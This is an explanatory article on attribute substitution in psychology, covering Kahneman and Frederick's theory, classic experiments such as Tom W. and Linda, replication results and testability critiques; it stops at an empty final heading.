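# Attribute substitution: answering an easier question in place of a hard one

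## How an easier question takes the place of a harder one

In attribute substitution, a person trying to judge one property of something judges a related, easier property instead, without noticing the switch. Psychologists use this process to explain many quick judgments. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out the idea in a 2002 chapter called *Representativeness Revisited*.

In hiring, for example, an interviewer has to decide whether an applicant will do well in a job over several years. That depends on a good deal the interviewer cannot see, such as how the applicant works under pressure and how the job will change. After an hour, though, the interviewer has a clear sense of how well the applicant talked. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman (2011) imagines a colleague pointing out that the question was whether the candidate can succeed, but the panel seems to be answering "whether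 she interviews well".

In Kahneman and Frederick's terms, success in the job is the *target attribute*, the property the interviewer means to judge. Performance in the interview is the *heuristic attribute*, the easier property the interviewer judges instead. The switch happens because the two differ in *accessibility*, which is how easily something comes to mind. Kahneman (2002) explains accessibility with toy blocks in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. Someone who looks at a tower of blocks sees at once roughly how tall it is, but has to work out what area the blocks would cover if they lay flat. When the same blocks are spread on the floor, the area is obvious, but the height of the tower they could make takes effort to work out. Some impressions come to mind automatically whenever people look at a thing or think about it, such as its size, its distance, what it resembles,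 and whether it is good or bad, so these are easy to use as substitutes.

Kahneman concedes that psychology has no general theory of what makes a thought accessible. He thinks this is not a serious problem, because researchers can still test particular claims about accessibility. For example, if a property is less accessible, people should take longer to judge it, and they should do worse when they also have to hold several digits in memory.

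### From three heuristics to one process

The idea grew out of work that Kahneman began with Amos Tversky in 1969. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people assess probabilities and predict values with a small number of mental shortcuts, which they called heuristics. Kahneman (2016) recalled in *Heuristics and Biases* that they borrowed the word from research on problem solving, where it means a quick method that may not give a correct answer. One of the three heuristics they described is representativeness, in which people judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. Another is availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The third is anchoring, in which a number already in mind pulls an estimate toward it.

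Tversky and Kahneman never defined the term "heuristic", and described heuristics variously as principles, processes and sources of cues. Kahneman thought this vagueness did no harm, because there were only three heuristics and each was adequately defined. But it left unclear what the three had in common and how anyone would recognize a fourth.

The 2002 definition, quoted in Kahneman (2003), the journal version of *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, addresses both points. A person judges by a heuristic when he or she assesses the target attribute by "substituting another property of that object", one that comes to mind more readily. This single process explains how heuristics work in general, and it applies beyond uncertain events to judgments such as how happy one is, what punishment a crime deserves or how large a drawing is. Kahneman and Frederick also explained when people correct their first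 answer, which the 1974 article did not.

For that account they used two labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. *System 1* is fast, automatic and effortless thinking. *System 2* is slow, deliberate thinking that can check what comes to mind. Kahneman often writes about the systems as if they were two characters, but he calls System 1 fictitious. When he writes that System 1 does something, he means that a mental event happens automatically and fast.

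In an example from the 1974 article, people judge the distance of a mountain partly by how blurred its outline looks, so they overestimate the distance in haze and underestimate it on clear days. An observer knows whether the day is hazy and could allow for it, though Tversky and Kahneman had treated such errors as inevitable when people rely on this cue. With the addition, the error has two parts: an impression of distance that doesn't account for the haze, and the observer's failure to correct it using what they know.

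The new definition excludes anchoring. When someone reads a high price and then guesses high on another price, a particular value of the target attribute has temporarily become more accessible, but the person is still judging that attribute. The theory therefore no longer covers one of its three original heuristics, but it can cover any number of new ones, because Kahneman and Frederick set no limit on what may serve as a heuristic attribute.

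### The steps, and an illusion

One question in the Nobel lecture is what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Almost nobody knows the figure, and substitution occurs only when the answer is not readily available. It does not occur when people are asked for their birthday or whether they are thirsty, because they can answer directly. While looking for an answer to the relationship question, a person may think of related examples, perhaps couples who separated soon after one of them moved away. The ease with which these come to mind is itself an impression, which can be strong or weak. Because the question calls for a percentage, the person translates the strength of that impression into one, giving a high figure if several examples come quickly and a low one if none comes for a long time.

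At that point the person could still check the answer, and might realize that a breakup is more memorable than a couple quietly staying together. Usually people don't check, because the answer came easily and bears on the topic, which gives them little reason to doubt it. Kahneman describes people's monitoring of their own answers as lax, and cites a simple problem about the price of a bat and a ball that half of a group of Princeton students got wrong.

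Kahneman argues that people who answer an easier question still understand the one they were asked. He illustrates this with a picture of human figures in a corridor drawn in perspective. The reader has to say whether the figure on the right is larger, as printed on the page, than the one on the left. It looks larger, but the two are the same size. Viewers automatically see the drawing as a scene with depth, in which the right-hand figure is much farther away and so must be much bigger, and they use this three-dimensional size to judge size on the page. They still know that the question is about the printed figure, because if they had to estimate its size, they would answer in inches, not feet. Painters and experienced photographers do better, which fits this account, since practice has made size on the page accessible to them.

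The comparison between eye and judgment is imperfect, because a viewer who has measured the two figures still sees one as larger, while a person who notices answering the wrong question about relationships can drop the answer. Kahneman holds that people do correct or abandon such judgments once they notice the error.

### Tom W.

Researchers can check judgments of size in the corridor picture with a ruler, but they need another way to detect substitution in judgments of probability. Kahneman and Frederick call their method the *heuristic elicitation design*. One group of people judges the target attribute, another group judges the property that may be replacing it, and the researchers compare the answers. If people substitute, the two sets of answers should agree even where logic requires them to differ.

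The main example predates the term "attribute substitution". In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) described an invented graduate student, Tom W. He is intelligent but lacks true creativity, and he needs order and "neat and tidy systems". His writing is dull, apart from corny puns and flashes of science-fiction imagination. He has a strong drive for competence and little sympathy for other people, but a deep moral sense.

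Three groups worked with a list of nine fields of graduate study. The base-rate group, 69 people who did not get the sketch, estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each field. (A base rate is how common a category is before considering any specific evidence.) A second group of 65 people read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to the typical student in each, which is a measure of representativeness. The third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying each. Kahneman and Tversky told them that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom W.'s senior year of high school, based on projective tests, a kind of personality test with a poor reputation for accuracy.

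The group averages came out as follows, with 1 as the most similar or most likely field.

| Field | Estimated base rate | Mean similarity rank | Mean likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
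| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the less populated fields, and Kahneman gives the correlation between representativeness and estimated base rates as -.65. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and -1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.) A careful forecaster would give the sketch little weight, because it rests on weak evidence, and would rely mainly on the base rates, which would rank large fields high for likelihood. But Tom W. resembles the students of the large fields least, so the correlation between similarity and likelihood should be negative. It would be about -.65 for a forecaster who ignored the sketch altogether, but the actual correlation between representativeness and judged probability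 was .97.

The published figures differ slightly, but the argument is the same with either set. The 1973 article reports a correlation of -.65 between judged likelihood and base rates. In 2003, Kahneman gave correlations of -.62 between similarity and base rates and .98 between similarity and probability.

Comparing two of the fields shows the size of the error. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the sketch equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more often such a sketch would describe a computer science student than a student of humanities or education. The base-rate estimates put the prior odds at about 3 to 1 against computer science, so the ratio would have to be about 3 just to make the two fields equally likely. More than 95% of the psychology students put computer science ahead. They might have been right if the sketch had been accurate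 and informative, but they had little faith in its source. When Kahneman and Tversky asked how often predictions from projective tests would pick the right field out of nine, the median answer was 23%. By the base-rate group's estimates, naming humanities and education every time would be right 20% of the time.

Ignorance of base rates does not explain the result. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people in a further study about a student called Don, without describing him, the likelihood rankings correlated .74 with the base rates. People in that study also ranked fields for five boys from short sketches. One group had read that such predictions are right about 55% of the time, and another that they are right about 27% of the time. The lower figure made the second group less confident in its first choices (.56 against .70) but did not bring its rankings significantly closer to the base rates.

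The first impression was also hard to change. In an earlier version of the paper, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) report that they then told the psychology students that Tom W. was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and asked for a theory connecting his personality to his choice of career. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate. Most explained the choice by something in Tom W. himself, such as his deep moral sense.

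The correlation of .97 is between two groups' average ranks for nine fields, and averages can agree more closely than individuals do. Kahneman points out that the average ranks are widely spread, which happens only when most people in a group rank the fields in much the same way. He also considers whether people simply took "likely" to mean "similar". He allows something like this for another study, in which judged chances of winning 20 basketball games correlated .99 with ratings of the teams' relative strength, because relative strength is a fair reading of that question. But he finds it very unlikely that educated people think probability is the same thing as similarity. The answers about Don support him, since people had no trouble ranking by likelihood when they had nothing to judge similarity by.

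### From attributes to questions

Nine years later, in chapter 9 of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recast the theory for general readers. He observes that people are rarely stumped. A problem such as 17 × 24 brings no answer to mind, but people usually have opinions about whatever comes their way, including matters they know little about. He proposes that they arrive at these opinions by answering a simpler question than the one they meant to answer. He calls the intended question the *target question* and the simpler one the *heuristic question*.

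He gives a table of such pairs. People deciding how much to give to save an endangered species go by how much emotion they feel when they think of dying dolphins. People deciding how to punish a financial adviser who preys on the elderly go by their anger at financial predators. People predicting the president's popularity in six months use the president's popularity today, without working out what will happen in politics in between. The new vocabulary is looser than the 2002 definition, which referred to another property of the same object. In the first pair, the endangered species need not be a dolphin, so the two questions can be about different objects.

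Two further ideas help explain how substitution happens. The first is what Kahneman calls the *mental shotgun*. People who intend one mental computation often carry out others as well. In an experiment he describes, listeners pressed a key whenever two spoken words rhymed. They were slower for "vote" and "goat" than for "vote" and "note", although they only heard the words and spelling was irrelevant to the task. Experiments like this are evidence that people compute answers they didn't intend to, but they don't demonstrate substitution, because the listeners still identified the rhymes correctly and only took longer.

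The answer to the easier question then has to be converted into an answer to the original one, as when anger has to be turned into a prison term. People can do this by *intensity matching*, which means carrying the strength of an impression from one scale to another. This is possible because both scales run from weak to strong. In Kahneman's example, readers know only that Julie, a student, read fluently at age four. They can easily say how tall a man would have to be to be as tall as Julie was precocious. Six feet is too little and seven feet is probably too much. They predict her college grades the same way. In Kahneman's account, a person first places her early reading on a scale of precocity, at perhaps the 95th percentile, and then finds the grade average at the 95th percentile, which is near 3.7.

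Giving Julie's grades the same percentile as her early reading makes the forecast too high. Matching percentiles would be correct only if early reading predicted grades perfectly. Otherwise, her distance from the mean in reading, measured in standard deviations, has to be multiplied by the correlation, which brings the estimate closer to the average. Intensity matching omits this step. If both measures followed a normal curve, the 95th percentile in reading would be about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of .3, the best guess for Julie's grades would then be .3 × 1.64, or about half a standard deviation above the mean, which is roughly the 69th percentile.

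Swapping a hard question for an easier one can also be a useful method. In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya advised people who cannot solve a problem to look for an easier one that they can solve. Kahneman contrasts this advice with the heuristics he describes in chapter 9, which "are not chosen". Pólya's reader picks the easier problem deliberately, knows that it is different, and still has to ask how its solution bears on the original. Someone who substitutes without choosing to has no reason to ask how the two questions are related, and may never find out that the original one was hard.

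## Which easier answers are used: typical cases, feelings and recent thoughts

The evidence for attribute substitution is stronger for some substitutes than for others. The Tom W. experiment belongs to the best-studied group, in which people judge a whole category by its typical member. Other experiments concern feelings or recent thoughts, and some of these replicated poorly.

### Typical cases

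Kahneman begins with a picture of lines of various lengths. People can see roughly how long the average line is, but finding the total length takes effort. Categories are similar. When people think about bank tellers, a typical one comes to mind at once, but a sense of how many there are does not.

People use a *prototype heuristic* when they judge a whole set by its typical member, which replaces a sum with an average. If a set has *n* items worth *m* each on average, its total value is *nm*. Doubling the number of items doubles the total but leaves the average unchanged, so someone who judges by the average will give the size of the set too little weight, an error called *extension neglect*. Adding an item worth *x*, where *x* is positive but smaller than *m*, raises the total to *nm + x* and lowers the average to *(nm + x)/(n + 1)*. We should therefore expect people to sometimes value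 a set less after a good item is added to it.

The standard example of extension neglect is a 1993 study by Desvousges and colleagues. Separate groups said what they would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The estimates per household were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the offer by only 10%, though the value of saving them need not rise in proportion to their number. In another survey, people in Toronto said they would pay almost as much to clean up the lakes in one small region of Ontario as to clean up every lake in the province.

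When people judge a past experience, they also neglect how long it lasted. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that took from 4 to 66 minutes. The patients' ratings of the whole procedure afterwards correlated .03 with its length, and .67 with the average of the pain at its worst and the pain just before the end. Those two moments are memorable, but their average is not the average of the whole procedure.

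A follow-up trial tested the other prediction. For half the patients, chosen at random, the physician left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination, without moving it. The extra minute was uncomfortable but not severely painful, and these patients rated the whole procedure more favorably than the others did, although they had been through more discomfort. In a similar experiment, people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and the other hand for the same 60 seconds plus another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, a substantial majority chose the longer one.

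The same thing happens with prices. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) describes experiments with dinnerware, gifts and ice cream. In the version of the dinnerware study that Kahneman reports, one set had 24 pieces, all in good condition. The other had the same 24 plus 7 more good pieces and 9 broken ones. People who saw only one set would pay an average of $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, even though the larger had more good pieces. People who saw both would pay more for the larger set.

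Hsee also found that people thought someone who gave a $45 scarf was more generous than someone who gave a $55 coat, probably because they compared the scarf with other scarves and the coat with other coats. Less seemed better here too, but each gift was a single item, not a set that people could judge by its average or typical member.

*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a conference on improving psychological research, describes a repeat of three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. The effect appeared each time, with gaps between groups of .99, .32 and .76 standard deviations, compared with .70, .74 and .97 in the originals. Support was weaker for the more obvious finding that people prefer the larger option when they see both.

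### Linda and the urns

The best-known test of a prototype heuristic uses an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people read this description and ranked eight statements about her present life. One was that she is a bank teller, and another that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Some people ranked the statements by how well Linda fits them, and others by how probable they are.

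The average rankings of the group judging similarity and the group judging probability correlated .99. In the first group, 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", as did 89% of the second. This order is reasonable for similarity but impossible for probability, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call the error the *conjunction fallacy*.

One objection is that people who see both statements may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". In another version, which Collins describes in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, each person saw only one of the two statements, in a list of five. With 1 as the most probable, the feminist bank teller still had an average rank of 3.3, against 4.4 for the bank teller.

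In a preregistered replication with 1,032 people, Wong, Cheng, Feldman and their co-authors again found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, so it may depend on the particular sketch. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports significantly fewer errors when people had a mild incentive to answer correctly, and far fewer when they could consult each other, especially in groups of three. These results fit the idea that people drop an intuitive answer once they notice the problem, but they also suggest that the error matters less where people have money at stake and colleagues to ask.

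The same substitution can affect how people weigh evidence. Suppose one urn holds 70% red balls and 30% white, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the urn is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each white ball divides them by 7/3, so the odds are 7/3 to the power of (red balls minus white balls). Three red balls and no white ones give odds of about 12.7 to 1, or a 93% chance that the urn is the mostly red one.

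| Sample | Red minus white | Probability of the mostly red urn | Proportion of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 0 white | 3 | 93% | 100% |
| 4 red, 3 white | 1 | 70% | 57% |
| 7 red, 3 white | 4 | 97% | 70% |

The last sample combines the other two. Adding the second sample to the first makes it more probable that the urn is the mostly red one, but it lowers the proportion of red balls from 100% to 70%. A person who judges by the proportion will be most confident after the first sample, even though the last is the strongest evidence. Kahneman made up these samples, but in experiments with similar ones, people's confidence followed the proportion.

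People do take size into account, but only if they know it, something reminds them that it matters, and they realize that their first impression left it out. These conditions are easily met when one person judges many cases that vary in size, because the experiment draws attention to size. Even then, people adjust only slightly, and in the wrong way. Ten more seconds should worsen a loud noise more than a quiet one, but in people's ratings the extra time made both worse by about the same amount. Kahneman thinks people started from their impression of the sound and adjusted it slightly for duration.

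Statistical training helps too, though mainly when the problem is transparent. When the only task was to compare the two statements about Linda, people with a statistical background made far fewer errors, while those without one still made many. People also neglect base rates less consistently when the experimenter states them outright than they did in the Tom W. problem.

Several of these findings have separate explanations. Kahneman's main argument for a common explanation is that misunderstanding the experimenter might explain people's answers to the Linda problem, but would not explain why people choose to keep a hand in cold water for longer.

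### Feelings

The people who offered $80 to save birds may have chosen an amount that matched how sorry they felt for the birds, rather than averaging anything. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call this use of a feeling to answer a more complicated question the *affect heuristic*. Kahneman considers it probably the most important development in research on heuristics in decades. He cites evidence that everything people encounter strikes them as good or bad to some degree, sometimes without their awareness. If so, people have a feeling available as a substitute answer to almost any question.

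*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) starts from the fact that people who think a technology is risky tend to think it has few benefits. In reality, a medicine can be both dangerous and very useful, and people have little reason to keep using something that is dangerous and useless. The pattern makes sense if people judge both risk and benefit by one overall feeling. Those who like nuclear power, for example, would then rate its benefits high and its risks low, and those who dislike it would do the opposite.

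In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues made people judge quickly, which left less time for analysis, and the inverse relationship between judged risks and benefits grew stronger. In the second, they gave people information meant to make a technology seem better or worse overall. For example, someone might read that its benefits are high but learn nothing about its risks. Judgments of both risks and benefits changed as the theory predicts.

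*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) reports two larger studies that repeated the information experiment and again found a strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, across three technologies. Contrary to prediction, telling people that benefits were low did not make them think the risks were higher. People in the information experiment may also have been reasoning rather than relying on feeling, since someone who reads that a technology is very useful might infer that engineers have worked hard to make it safe. The effect of time pressure is harder to explain that way. Efendić and colleagues also found some evidence that the relationship can depend on a person's mood, which suggests more directly that feelings are involved.

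If people use one feeling to answer many questions, their answers should be similar. Kahneman and Ritov (1994) asked people to evaluate 37 public causes in several ways, including how important the problem was, how much they would donate, whether they supported government action and how much moral satisfaction a donation would bring. The four rankings were all very similar, even though a cause can be important without being a good use of a private donation.

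Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) gave the same explanation for punitive damages, the sums a jury orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. They proposed that jurors judge how outraged they are and then convert the outrage into dollars by intensity matching. The conversion is the difficult part because a dollar scale has no top and jurors have no guide to what sum corresponds to moderate outrage, so two equally angry jurors may arrive at very different awards.

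### The previous question

The remaining experiments concern questions about happiness. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes the theory behind them, which is that people do not have a stored answer to the question of how satisfied they are with their lives. They have to work one out when asked, and they may rely on whatever is on their minds, such as the subject of an earlier question or their mood at the time. Researchers have tested the effects of earlier questions and mood separately.

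The main experiment on how earlier questions affect later answers comes from *Priming and communication*, by Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988). They asked 360 undergraduates how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the last month. The correlation between the answers was negligible when the happiness question came first, but .66 when the dating question came first. According to Kahneman, the dating question made students think about how satisfied they were with that part of their lives, and they then used this feeling to answer the question about life as a whole.

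A correlation of .66 means that the number of dates accounts for about 44% (.66 squared) of the variation in reported happiness. Kahneman argues that the true link is stronger, because both answers are imprecise measures. But dating is part of life, so a student who gives it too much weight is still partly answering the question about happiness. The study also found that students' use of the earlier answer depended on norms of conversation, such as not repeating what one has just said. A student who follows that norm might take "life in general" to mean everything except dating.

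Later studies found much smaller effects. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) could not reproduce the large differences in several experiments on question order, and their meta-analysis showed that most earlier studies had also found small ones. They argued that researchers should not expect large effects, because important parts of life, such as health and romantic relationships, are on people's minds anyway, so a question about them has little effect. Unimportant ones, such as public transportation, do not seem relevant to happiness even after a question about them.

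Research on longer interviews has found similar results. In *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*, by Lucas, Freedman and Cornman, people rated their life satisfaction twice within an hour, and the questions in between had only a small effect on the second rating. But at least one study with a big sample found a larger effect. People in Gallup surveys reported moderately lower life satisfaction after questions about politics (Deaton, 2012). A single question that brought their attention back to their own lives removed the effect.

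### Mood and the weather

In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) tested whether people use their current mood to judge their whole lives. In one experiment, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in detail, and those who described a happy one then reported higher life satisfaction. In the other, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. Those called on rainy days reported lower life satisfaction, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their mood as information about their lives, but stop when they have another explanation for it. This study fits attribute substitution better than the dating study does, because rain is not evidence of how well a person's life is going.

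The samples were very small, though. The telephone study divided its 84 people among six conditions, or about 14 in each. Yap and colleagues (2017) reviewed the research on mood and life satisfaction and found an average of 11 people per group. Lucas points out that the published effects are also too large to be plausible. An exercise that changes mood can affect life satisfaction only through mood, so it should affect satisfaction less than it affects mood. If writing about a sad event lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation drop in mood lowers satisfaction by .3 standard deviations, then satisfaction should fall by only .3. The published effects were typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large as the usual effect of such exercises on mood itself.

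Yap and colleagues then ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most found no significant effect. The combined estimate was about .15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average.

Later research has also cast doubt on the weather result. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared the life satisfaction of almost a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered, and found no systematic effect. In Australia, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, report "robust evidence" that daily weather affects life satisfaction, while Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, describes the effect in the same research as basically zero. They can both be right, because with 90,000 survey observations researchers can detect an effect too small to matter in practice.

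Simonsohn also considers whether design differences could explain why the large surveys did not find what Schwarz and Clore found. The 1983 interviewer phoned people on days chosen for their likely effect on mood, such as the first sunny days of spring, while the surveys covered ordinary days. But the original result came from low satisfaction on the rainy days, which fell several days into a rainy period and therefore resembled the days before them. Lucas and Lawless also checked unusually sunny and unusually cloudy days and found no effect.

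Another difference is that people in the Australian survey had answered many other questions first, and might have connected their mood with those. Simonsohn replies that people in the 1983 study had been awake for hours before they were called, so they also had plenty of other things to connect their mood with. The Australian answers were no more variable than the 1983 ones, so variability did not make an effect harder to detect. He adds that the original difference between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is larger than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse.

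Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about how people explain their moods, and that the large surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could be right even if the weather has no effect on reported satisfaction.

*Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic* (O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that seems to support the theory. The researchers telephoned 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home, and used the questions from the weather study. The interviewer first asked 114 of them how the pandemic was making them feel. These patients rated their life satisfaction about one point out of ten higher than the other 86 did. The researchers conclude that the question led patients to blame their low mood on the pandemic and not on their lives.

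But the patients who heard the question also said they felt happier at that moment (by 0.64 points). Under Schwarz and Clore's theory, an explanation for a bad mood should change what people conclude from the mood, not the mood itself. Perhaps the patients were just glad that someone had asked how they were. The study cannot rule this out, because the other group heard no comparable question on any subject.

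Even a successful experiment of this kind would show only that people can use their mood to judge their lives. As Schimmack argues on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, it would not show that they do so in an ordinary survey, where nobody has manipulated their mood. Eid and Diener (2004) measured natural changes in people's mood and life satisfaction over three months. Mood varied considerably, but life satisfaction stayed fairly steady, and its short-term changes were only weakly related to changes in mood.

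## Whether the account can be tested

Kahneman writes that there is "no finite list of heuristic attributes". This gives the theory a wide range, but it also makes errors easy to explain after the fact. If the theory can explain every possible answer, no answer can count against it. Suppose people estimate how dangerous a city is. If they overestimate the danger, a psychologist can propose that they judged by how easily crimes came to mind. If they underestimate it, the psychologist can propose that they judged by how much they like the city. If they get it right, the psychologist can propose that System 2 corrected their first impression.

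### Labels without a mechanism

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a similar charge against the original heuristics in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), six years before Kahneman and Frederick published their definition. He complained that the heuristics "at once explain too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody has specified when people use them or what mental steps they involve, and too much because a researcher can fit one of them to almost any result. For example, a researcher can cite representativeness when people ignore base rates, or say that people anchored on the base rate and adjusted too little when they give it too much weight. Gigerenzer compares this to Molière's joke that opium makes people sleepy because of its sleep-inducing properties.

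Gigerenzer wants models that set out the steps of a judgment. His own group proposed one called Take the Best. Someone judging which of two cars is faster looks first at the cue that best predicts speed, perhaps engine power. If the cars differ on that cue, the person picks the better one and stops. If they tie, the person goes on to the next best cue. The model would be wrong if the cars' weight affected the choice even when their engine power differed. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) count the move "from vague labels to computational models" among the field's main advances.

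The 2002 definition partly answers this complaint, since it specifies what heuristics have in common and excludes anchoring. But Kahneman still uses anchoring to explain how people adjust a first impression, so both explanations that Gigerenzer objected to remain available. The definition also does not specify which substitute people will use when several come to mind equally easily. A voter who wonders whether a candidate would govern well, for example, could go by the candidate's looks, manner or party.

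Shah and Oppenheimer (2008), in *Heuristics Made Easy*, treat substitution as only one way of saving effort. They start from a full calculation, in which a person scores each option by

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is the value of a cue, such as a car's fuel efficiency, and each *w* is the weight that cue should get. People can save effort by looking at fewer cues, using cues that are easier to retrieve, simplifying the weights, combining less of the information or comparing fewer options. Attribute substitution involves the first two. Someone who gives every cue the same weight also saves effort, but has not necessarily replaced the question with an easier one.

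Evidence that people use a shortcut therefore does not show that they are substituting one question for another. For example, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had proposed that people follow a moral heuristic of punishing betrayals of trust, and that it works by substitution. About two thirds of participants did punish betrayals. But Shah and Oppenheimer argue that if people are answering "Is this a betrayal of trust?" instead of "Is this immoral?", betrayal should be the only cue they use, and the question about betrayal should be the easier one. Nobody had checked either point. They raise the same objection to the "warm glow" heuristic, in which people supposedly judge how familiar something is by how much they like it. Liking accounted for only a modest part of the variation in familiarity ratings.

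This standard is stricter than Kahneman's, which allows people to adjust their first impression. But without a standard of this kind, almost any correlation would count as substitution. Shah and Oppenheimer also warn against proposing a "utility heuristic", by which people choose using a single attribute, the total utility of each option. Total utility is what is hard to calculate, so this would only rename the full calculation.

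### Measuring the substitute

Kahneman's best answer is the heuristic elicitation design he developed with Frederick. The Tom W. study allowed for a negative result, because one group's similarity rankings could have failed to match the other group's probability rankings. Kahneman and Tversky made a related argument in their 1996 exchange with Gigerenzer, that representativeness does not need to be defined in advance because researchers can measure it.

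Gigerenzer accepts that research can begin with loosely defined terms, but thinks psychologists must eventually say more precisely what they are measuring. Kahneman and Tversky used "representativeness" for the match between a sample and a population, an act and an actor, and even the price of gold and a model of the world economy. Ratings can establish that people find Tom W. similar to a computer science student, but they do not explain why, so a researcher needs new ratings for every new case.

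The design makes the theory testable, but only for the substitutions someone has used it to study. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman lists everyday substitutions, such as judging a president's future popularity by their present popularity. These are plausible suggestions, and each would need its own study.

Even a correlation close to 1 can have several explanations. In the basketball study, team strength and judged chances of winning correlated at .99. People may have substituted strength for probability. Kahneman concedes that they may instead have taken the question to be about which team is stronger. Or they may have understood the question and estimated the chances from the teams' strength, because stronger teams usually win. To tell substitution from sensible forecasting, a researcher could vary something that affects the chance of winning but not the strength of the teams, such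 as which team plays at home.

The Tom W. study does separate these two, because similarity and base rates favored different fields. But it does not rule out that people understood "likely" in an unusual way. Gigerenzer points out that the dictionary meanings of "probable" include "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth". For the Linda problem, he cites studies in which about 20 to 50% of participants seemed to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

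Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word "probable" by having people bet on a dice game, and conjunction errors were still fairly common. A bettor who wants to win has no reason to choose the more plausible outcome over the more probable one, so a misunderstanding of "probable" cannot explain these errors. Gigerenzer replies that the errors in the dice problem largely disappeared when Fiedler (1988) asked people for frequencies. In the Linda problem, frequency questions reduced the error rate from about 85% to 20% or less. The new wording might have clarified the question, or it might have made the right answer easier to find. Reinterpreting "probable" probably accounts for some of the answers about Linda, but it is a poor explanation of the bets.

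### Predicting when people will correct themselves

Saying that System 2 stepped in explains little unless we can predict when it will. Kahneman denies that the argument is circular, because psychologists already know a good deal about what brings a statistical rule to mind. Nisbett, Krantz and their colleagues gave people problems with the same formal structure but different content. People reasoned statistically most often about games of chance, sometimes about sports and rarely about the psychology of individuals. In other research, people used base rates more when told to think like statisticians than when told to think like psychologists. System 2 is also less likely to correct an intuitive answer under time pressure or at the wrong time of day, such as the evening for morning people.

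Some of these predictions could easily have failed. If thoughtful people correct an error only when something alerts them to it, they should do better than others when they see two versions of a problem, but not when they see only one. An early study had suggested that people who enjoy thinking are less affected by a problem's wording even when they see a single version. LeBoeuf and Shafir did not find this in a larger study, but the more thoughtful people answered more consistently when each person saw both versions.

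Kahneman concludes that researchers should normally show each person only one version of a problem, since seeing several reveals to them which factor matters. This is reasonable, but it means many experiments in which the bias disappears cannot count against the theory. The known conditions also predict whether errors should become more or less common, but not by how much. Kahneman says people override an intuition if the rule comes to mind early enough, but he offers no separate measure of how early that is.

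Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage have a more exact explanation of why frequencies help. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient with a positive test (*D*) has a disease (*H*). With percentages, the doctor has to calculate

P(H|D) = P(H)P(D|H) / [P(H)P(D|H) + P(not H)P(D|not H)]

With counts, the probability that someone who tests positive is sick is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of sick people who test positive and *b* is the number of healthy people who do. Counts should therefore help, because they remove steps from the calculation, but relative frequencies such as "10% of patients" should not. In one set of experiments, counts roughly tripled the proportion of answers that followed Bayes' rule, to about half. A defender of attribute substitution can say that counts make the right answer more accessible, but no one could have used that explanation to predict which kind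 of frequency would work.

### The bat and the ball

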